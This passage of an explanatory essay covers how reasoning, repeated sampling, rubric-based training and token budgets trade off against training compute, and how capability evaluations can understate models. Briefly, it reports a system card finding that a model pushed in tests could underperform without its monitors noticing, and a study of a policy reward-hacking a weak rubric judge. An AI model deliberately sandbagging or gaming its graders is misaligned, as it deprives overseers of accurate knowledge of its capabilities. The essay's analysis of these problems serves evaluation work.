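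These two models, released on the same day, each have settings for low and high reasoning effort, and the benefit of longer reasoning varied from test to test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, as one would expect if the smaller model lacked some of the abilities those tests require. The ratios are rough because each model's rate of gain was calculated from only two settings.

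Longer reasoning had diminishing returns in every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Newer models scored higher than older ones with the same number of tokens, and on most tests their best score came at a larger token budget, but their scores still levelled off. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at every token budget.

The analysis is observational, which weakens these findings. It compares models from different developers and periods instead of varying one model's training compute with everything else fixed, and the models with more training compute may also have had better data or more reinforcement learning. Models may also write more on questions that are harder for them. Some of the flattening could therefore come from which models use the most tokens, rather than from a limit on what extra tokens can do. Most training compute figures for closed models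 are estimates, and the data don't cover sampling many answers and choosing among them.

Even so, the exchange rate agrees with earlier ones. Ord puts the value of ten times as much inference compute at 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute, citing Villalobos and Atkinson. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a formula for combining the two:

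effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

Ruiloba Portilla's 1.4 is the inverse of that 0.7. The token counts give 0.86, which is also within the range.

The range is still wide enough to change a decision. Saving a factor of ten in training compute takes between 10 and 100 times the inference compute. In the break-even example, a multiplier of 10 gives 11 billion queries, 25 gives 3.4 billion, and 100 gives 780 million.

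The formula also can't be extended indefinitely. It implies that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times its normal inference compute. Forethought warns that many techniques plateau before then, and most of that compute might be wasted on an older model such as GPT-4. But where the plateau occurs depends on training. OpenAI showed o3 improving with budgets up to 10,000 times what its small reasoning model o1-mini had used. Reasoning training can therefore move the plateau, the vertical arm of the L, as well as raise the score at a given budget.

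### Training a model that will answer many times

So far, the larger model has been compute-optimal in the usual sense, which ignores what happens after training. A developer who expects heavy use can do better with a smaller model trained on more data. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the quality of the model, measured by its loss, and minimized

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

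A smaller N reduces the compute per token in both training and use, but the model then needs more training tokens to reach the same loss. For a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens in use, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer cuts total compute by 17 percent. Training a smaller model for longer becomes worthwhile at around a billion requests. Below that level of demand, the Chinchilla recipe is close to the minimum total compute, so using it in the break-even example introduces little error.

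Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to check whether small models keep improving with very large amounts of training data. The models kept improving, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest one, but more slowly than the formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicted.

That calculation assumes one answer per request. With repeated sampling, a smaller model has another advantage, because the same budget pays for more attempts. Roberts and colleagues included this in their Train-to-Test scaling laws, which choose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and samples k together. One version minimizes a predicted loss,

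L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

subject to separate limits on training and inference compute:

6 × N × D ≤ C(train) and 2 × N × k ≤ C(inference)

The first three terms have the same form as in the Chinchilla formula, and the last is the loss from taking too few samples. Here, loss means the negative logarithm of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Using the whole inference budget gives k = C(inference)/2N, so doubling the model's size halves the number of samples. Increasing N therefore reduces the second term but raises the last one. The best model is smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal one, and the training compute saved is used to train on more data. A second version predicts accuracy directly, accounts for differences in question difficulty, and makes the optimal model even smaller.

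Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They trained 21 of these themselves on unusually large amounts of data for their size. With equal budgets for training and inference, the best of the heavily trained models beat the best conventional one on all eight tests. Some of the pass@k scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Heavily trained model | Conventional model |
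|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 49.9 (37M) | 27.3 (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9 (37M) | 18.4 (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6 (84M) | 5.8 (901M) |
| SciQ (school science) | 1.2 (37M) | 0.2 (611M) |

On LAMBADA, the 37-million-parameter model's training budget covered about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 tokens per parameter. The 455-million-parameter model's covered about 21 tokens per parameter. The inference budget allowed the smaller model 27 attempts per question and the larger model two.

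The heavily trained models also did better after fine-tuning, on all three tests that came with training questions. After one kind of fine-tuning, the best of them scored 66.8 percent on SciQ, compared with 57.6 percent for the best conventional model. The recommended amount of data per parameter fell somewhat, probably because heavily trained models are harder to fine-tune.

Developers already train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla recipe recommends, mainly to make ordinary use cheaper. Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, or 857 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the typical model's size, relative to the Chinchilla optimum for its training compute, has been shrinking by about 42 percent a year. The Train-to-Test results suggest training even smaller models on even more data if they will make many attempts at each problem.

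It is uncertain how far inference compute can replace training compute, because every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues extend their predictions to training runs of 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times the budget in the table above. The tests were also simple, and scores on some were close to zero. A very small model may never solve the problems people want a frontier model for, however many samples it generates.

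Scoring by pass@k matters even more, because it assumes a perfect checker that picks the best of the small model's 27 attempts. If the system had to choose an answer by voting instead, the small model could lose much of its advantage, since voting helps weak models less. Repeating the experiment with voting or a trained verifier would show whether small, heavily trained models are also the best choice when the correct answers aren't known.

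## Why math word problems may overstate the gains available elsewhere

Math word problems have features that make voting, verifiers and long reasoning work unusually well, and many of the tasks people give language models lack at least one of those features.

Word problems have the short, exact answers that voting needs, but forty stories written to the same prompt will all be different.

Checking a math answer against a key takes almost no time, so verifiers and reinforcement learning can use reliable feedback from millions of attempts. Clinical advice has no such key. Several replies to a worried patient may be good, and a doctor would have to read each one to judge it. In a long project, such as developing a drug, feedback also arrives late. If reinforcement learning needed 1,000 rounds of feedback and each round took a week, training would take about 19 years.

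A math word problem is hard because the model has to carry out a series of steps. The problem includes nearly every fact the model needs, apart from common knowledge such as the number of cookies in a dozen. Recalling an obscure scientist's birthday, by contrast, takes no steps, and a model that never saw the date in training can't derive it.

Researchers also tend to choose tests on which their methods do well. Davidson and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the highest gains in their survey may not transfer to other datasets. A hospital would apply the same method to the records it has, whether or not they suit the method, so its gain may be smaller.

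### Chain of thought outside mathematics

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons, with the following average gains:

| Type of task | Gain from chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning (such as sorting words) | 14.2 |
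| Math | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets of their own choosing and saw the same pattern, so it can't be due only to the habits of people promoting a method. Chain of thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but by little or nothing on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On the 13 datasets that tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, it brought a statistically significant improvement in 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset, and 26 of those 59 involved MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

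Both exams include math. Sprague and colleagues found that MMLU questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response accounted for as much as 95 percent of the total gain. An equals sign is a crude marker of math, because its presence depends partly on how the model answered, but the result suggests that most of the gain on a general exam came from questions that involve calculation.

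A further experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The models turned GSM8K problems into short Python programs and logic problems into formal statements. They then answered directly from this plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software that could run it. In many cases, the plan alone helped little. Most of the benefit came from working through it, and using the software usually did better still. On these problems, chain of thought mainly makes up for the lack of a calculator or logic solver, whereas a question about everyday life contains nothing for such a tool to compute.

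Davidson and colleagues calculated compute-equivalent gains of mostly 1.2 to 2 for less mathematical tests, which is consistent with this pattern. But both sets of results are about prompting, and most of the models predate reasoning training.

### Reasoning models across benchmarks

Reasoning training has helped more widely. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their plain counterparts on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. The gains still varied a lot in size. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as high on a mock AIME as on the science test GPQA Diamond.

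Scores barely improved on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photo was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing, which asks for short fiction. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers can't easily check fiction, and that GeoBench depends partly on how well a model handles images. Neither explanation fits every test. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also involves images. They also did well on AidanBench, a test of original answers to open-ended questions, where o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a model known for its writing and probably trained with more compute.

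The 10 percent figure describes benchmarks, most of which use tasks with clear answers because those are easy to mark. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56 percent of everyday use involves open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming. The share of real tasks that gain little from reasoning could therefore be well above 10 percent.

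### Facts that reasoning can and can't recover

On factual questions, a little reasoning often helps a lot, but more of it adds almost nothing. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without access to search. One test, SimpleQA, asks for obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Voting over 15 samples instead of taking one did not change o3-mini's accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that improved consistently with voting, gained only 4 points on SimpleQA.

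Switching reasoning on in the first place made a much bigger difference for some models. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on SimpleQA and on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died):

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
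| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with fewer than 500 reasoning tokens per question. The prompt told it to say when it didn't know, and some of the increase came from attempting more questions, 56 percent instead of 45 percent. But its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 45 to 74 percent.

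Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau with a result from information theory. Let A be the right answer to a question c, M the trained model and R the answer that the system finally submits. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Long reasoning and voting only process what the model already contains, so the submitted answer can't carry more information about the truth than the model does. The inequality holds for any technique that doesn't bring in outside information. It leaves open how much of a model's stored knowledge a direct answer already uses.

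In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and could recall them. To check storage, they showed a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it fill in the missing detail. They then asked about the same fact in four ways without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't consistently answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly available, compared with 5 to 20 percent of those that weren't stored.

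Reasoning may help on questions with no steps partly because it adds tokens, regardless of their content. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model scored 26.2 percent on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning, though the effect weakened beyond about 2,000 tokens. Older models had gained nothing from rows of dots on math and multiple-choice questions, so modern reasoning models may make better use of filler tokens, or recall may benefit from them more than arithmetic does.

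Gekhman and colleagues recovered most of the gain in pass@k by putting facts the model had mentioned while reasoning into a new prompt with reasoning switched off. They first removed any statement that gave away the answer. Related facts seem to help the model recall the right one, but answers were more often false when the reasoning contained invented facts.

Training a larger model, by contrast, adds facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts missing from Google's Gemma 3 fell from 85 percent in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter version. Scaling should therefore improve a small model's factual recall much more than reasoning can, which would keep the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning low. If a model has already stored nearly every fact on the test, more training can add little, so reasoning could provide a large compute-equivalent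 gain. That is probably the case for prominent facts from Wikipedia, and much less so for obscure facts found elsewhere.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which more reasoning makes some models less accurate. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but as its reasoning budget grew, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent and it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable under the same conditions.

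Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Adding a few examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

Logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house, are the hardest to fit into a simple account of why extra reasoning helps on word problems. Like math problems, they have unique, easily checked answers and require long chains of deduction. Gema and colleagues let models decide how long to reason, sampled five answers per puzzle and ranked them by length. The longer answers were less accurate. Length may not have caused the errors, because a model that has made a mistake may keep writing as it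 tries to resolve a contradiction. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, the results were mixed.

The same study found no such decline on GSM8K or three other sets of arithmetic problems. Someone who tested long reasoning only on those problems would conclude it was harmless.

Training can change whether longer reasoning helps. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, a 2025 study of models that answer questions about sound, the untrained model performed much worse when it reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer made longer reasoning useful, though the best score, 77.1 percent, came from reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

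### Large gains in code, and small ones at the top of GSM8K

Programming offers the clearest evidence that checking matters more than mathematical content. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2022 method in which a model writes its own coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter discards the solutions that fail, and the model trains on the rest. The method used about 0.04 percent of the original training compute, and the smallest model improved by more than it would have from 22 times as much training.

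In a related experiment, training a small model on a larger model's unchecked solutions raised its score from 7.5 to 21.5 percent. Training it on solutions the interpreter had checked raised the score to 38.2 percent, more than doubling the improvement.

Much cybersecurity work can be checked in a similar way, because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails and an agent can try again. Google's Big Sleep worked under these conditions, using a debugger, but its one discovery doesn't show how large the gain was.

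Some high figures in Davidson and colleagues' survey come from ordinary language tasks. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt had a compute-equivalent gain above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and letting a model look up similar passages had a gain above 43 at predicting text from one dataset. Both techniques had lower gains on other tests, so choosing favorable benchmarks may be as much of a problem here as in math.

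GSM8K can also make a technique look less useful than it is. A technique that halves a model's errors adds 30 points if the model starts at 40 percent, but only two if it starts at 96 percent. Using an S-shaped curve to convert scores to compute only partly corrects for this. If log-odds rise by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, going from 40 to 70 percent equals an 18-fold increase in compute, while going from 96 to 98 percent equals only a 5-fold increase. Errors in the answer key may also make 98 percent unattainable.

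### Training without an answer key

Developers are now trying to supply the missing signal for open-ended tasks. A common approach uses rubrics, lists of what a good response should contain or avoid. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. A second model scored responses against the criteria, and reinforcement learning used the score as the reward.

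On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, this did up to 31 percent better than training on the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. However, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to judge answers during training and to mark the final test, so some of the gain could have come from the model learning to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that judge. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models grade the same responses. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, the share that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. In these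 cases, the response typically met only part of the criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

A better judge kept that share between 15 and 21 percent, but it couldn't fix a rubric that left out things that matter. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they judged without it. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues studied one set of rubrics, so better ones might avoid this.

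Motwani and colleagues report more encouraging results for fiction, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and no human ratings during training. Their method rests on the idea that recognizing a good story is easier than writing one:

1. The model writes several stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion.
3. Each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
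4. Every 100 training steps, the program adds a criterion, which gets half the total weight.

Changing the target makes it harder for the model to exploit any one criterion. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time. On a separate fiction test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original in 73.9 percent of comparisons, while a model trained with a fixed rubric did so in 57.5 percent. The advantage was far smaller on Lech Mazur's Writing, one of the tests on which reasoning models had barely improved. The original model scored 77.0, the fixed-rubric model 80.3 and the model trained with a changing target 80.9.

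Converting a win rate into a compute-equivalent gain requires results from larger plain models in the same comparison. But the experiment does show that these techniques can improve creative writing. The untrained model could even improve its own work by writing several stories and picking the one that won the most pairwise comparisons. These comparisons replace a vote but take more compute, since 10 stories need 45 comparisons and 100 need 4,950.

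Another approach is to learn the reward from examples of good answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to distinguish reference answers from a model's attempts, and its judgments serve as the reward for training the model. On tasks where the researchers had an answer key but withheld it from training, a 32-billion-parameter judge eventually produced better results than rewards based on the key, but this took 4,000 steps, more than the models trained with the key received. The researchers then applied the method to scientific writing, which has no answer key for comparison.

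*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one study in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Writing remains hard, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that models trained without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

### Which features predict a large gain

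A task's subject is a poor guide to how much these techniques will help, because small changes to the task can determine whether they help at all. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions whose answers lie in hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut its wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

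Large gains are most likely when the necessary information is in the prompt, in the model's memory or available through a tool, and when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model has to work out. It also helps to have an easy, reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones, both in training and in use. Large gains aren't guaranteed even when all these conditions hold, as the logic puzzles show. The compute-equivalent gain also depends on how far the score can still rise and, as Minerva's results on MATH and GSM8K showed, on how much a larger training run would raise it.

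Medicine includes tasks at both extremes. Calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function takes several steps, uses known facts and has an answer that a program can check. Deciding how to tell the same patient about a poor prognosis may also draw on known facts, but it lacks the other two advantages. A large gain on dose calculations would be weak evidence that the same technique improves such conversations.

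## How capability evaluations can understate a model

If written reasoning, repeated sampling and tools can each raise a score as much as training with several times the compute, a test that leaves them out understates what the model can do. This is a particular problem for capability evaluations, which developers and governments run to find out what a model can do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The evaluator chooses a prompt, a set of tools, a number of attempts and a token budget, and somebody else may choose better ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that can attack computers, therefore treats a developer's own result as a lower bound on capability.

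Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured score and the score it would have got with better elicitation. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks, with one attempt and a million tokens for each, and it solves 40. The failures include 5 right answers in the wrong format and 7 tasks on which the model ran out of tokens while still making progress. With a clearer prompt and a larger token budget, it solves these 12 as well. The elicitation gap in the first test was at least 12 percentage points, since a third set-up might raise the score further. If the log-odds of success rise by 1 for every tenfold increase in training compute, going from 40 to 52 percent is equivalent to tripling the training compute.

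A score can also be too high. Test questions may leak into the training data, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can also train on a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark. A score is therefore a lower bound only on the model's ability at that benchmark, and the model may do worse on similar work outside it.

### Telling a weak model from a poor test

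In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) advises evaluators to read the failed attempts and sort them by cause. Some failures are spurious, meaning they have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have submitted an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused. In these cases, METR recommends fixing the problem and rerunning the task, or counting the attempt as a success.

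When a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, there is no obvious fix. METR's guidelines recommend that evaluators try to correct such weaknesses on a separate set of practice tasks, and count any that remain in the final test as failures. Other problems involve a tradeoff. For example, a model that checks every step catches more mistakes but may run out of tokens. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

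The guidelines count refusals as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning is likely to remove them. In 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and that an older model took over those tasks. The combined score may be accurate for customers, who meet the same safeguards, but it is a poor guide to what Mythos 5 can do.

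A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in tests, it could underperform without them noticing. This shows that the model can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted. Ordinary mistakes can also distort scores. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the test.

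### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The most thorough study of token budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study tested three generations of Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Adding AISI's earlier results on two sets of cybersecurity exercises brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

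All the models in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with three changes from common practice:

1. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, including everything the model read, wrote and reasoned.
2. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary, so it could work beyond its normal text limit.
3. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

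McFadyen and colleagues gave the model five attempts at each task with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's typical published budget to the tested one, combining both conditions:

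| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
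| HealthBench (hard subset) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath gain is very uncertain. The test used only 12 problems, so each was worth 8.3 points, and the average gain was less than one and a half problems. The problems were also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The small gains at the bottom of the table have different explanations. HealthBench scores hardly moved although the budget rose 625-fold. The TerminalBench budget rose by only 37 percent, and at the same rate of gain a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. Published limits for TerminalBench correspond to about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of its work on budgets, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports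 that going to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

### Help that a user may not have

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Repeated submission shows the effect more directly. Allowing more answers raised the score on this test by 25.2 points over the model's first answer when the model was told whether each one was right, and by 9.3 when it wasn't.

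A model that is told its answer is wrong can rule that answer out and try another. Someone who asks an expert-level question because they don't know the answer can't give the model this feedback, so a score measured with feedback overstates how well the model would do for that person. The score may be realistic for a programmer with good tests, or for an attacker who can see whether a computer attack has worked.

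The condition without feedback was also scored generously. As with pass@k, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good reply and then made it worse, while scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

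How a model uses its token budget also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 percent, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent. Newer models gained less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

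The best method can change with the budget, even for one model. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, the model solved 80 percent by sampling several programs and keeping the best one, and 58 percent by writing one program and revising it after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 78 percent by sampling and 93 percent by revising. An evaluator who compared the methods only at the smaller budget would have chosen sampling, which soon stops improving as the budget grows.

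### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves harder tasks, because it succeeds more often on tasks it can already solve, or because it needs fewer tokens and finishes within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

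Their statistical model gives the following differences between the oldest and newest models on tasks of average difficulty, with reach and reliability in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Cybersecurity tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
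| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark, and on three it improved significantly more on hard tasks than on easy ones. This helps explain why newer models benefit more from large budgets. Harder tasks usually take more tokens, so a tight limit hides the successes that distinguish a newer model from older ones. An older model that has started on a wrong approach may stick with it, however many tokens it has left. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving.

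AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, describes the same change. Many earlier models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly raised costs rather than performance. From November 2025, new models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after a model had used between 10 and 50 million tokens.

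AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

Evaluators often summarize an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the agent completes with a given probability. AISI set that probability at 80 percent for its cybersecurity tasks and estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours.

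Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60 percent steeper among models released over the past year. If horizons doubled every five months at 2.5 million tokens, for example, they would double about every three months at the larger budget.

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the length of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to

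(human time)^0.7 to (human time)^1.0

A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model finished one simulated exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The same relationship shows that tokens weren't the only limit. If they had been, a token budget 20 times as large would have allowed tasks 20 to 70 times as long. The estimated horizon grew only sevenfold, so some tasks were probably also beyond the models' abilities. This comparison is rough, because the relationship describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success 80 percent of the time.

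*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separates two effects that a time horizon combines. An agent that uses twice as many tokens to do twice as much work is not becoming less efficient, since a person would also spend more hours on the bigger job. Compute use becomes a problem when it rises much faster than the length of the task, and Redwood gives the example of an eightfold increase for a doubling of the time horizon. AISI's figures are better than that, since at Redwood's rate a 20-fold increase in compute would multiply the horizon by only 2.7.

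### How much capability remains untapped

Some AI safety researchers argue that released models have a lot of untapped capability. Developers move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the current one, and people keep finding ways to get more from existing models with little extra compute. For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM, and reasoning training improved GPT-4o. Even careful testing of either model beforehand would have missed the improvement. On this view, failing to think of another technique today is weak evidence that none exists.

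Others reply that the easy gains are gone. Developers now train their models extensively to act as agents, especially on tasks that a program can check, and this training may do most of what a clever scaffold once did. The main evidence is a comparison METR (2026) published in February, which tested whether Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products for their own models, could beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds on time horizon. METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a ReAct scaffold in 50.7 percent of the resamples, which is no better than chance. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5 percent. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

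METR's tests may have understated the commercial products' abilities. People normally use these products interactively, and Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also described its adaptation of the products as rough. Still, two companies with strong commercial reasons to look for large gains from scaffolding alone should have found some if they were available.

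METR's and AISI's results conflict less than they appear to. METR changed the scaffold and raised the budget fourfold on a set of mainly software tasks, while AISI raised the budget 20-fold on cybersecurity tasks and included newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from a larger budget on SWE-Bench Pro, which fits METR's result. The amount of untapped capability seems to depend on the task, and is probably smaller where developers have concentrated their training and where budgets are already large.

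A model that writes excellent code might still do badly at work that is hard to check, such as running a small business, because nobody has trained it for that work or built it good tools. One could roughly bound the gap between its measured and potential performance by assuming that, with enough effort, it would do as well in business as in programming. This assumption would be too pessimistic or too optimistic by an unknown amount, because the skills may not transfer.

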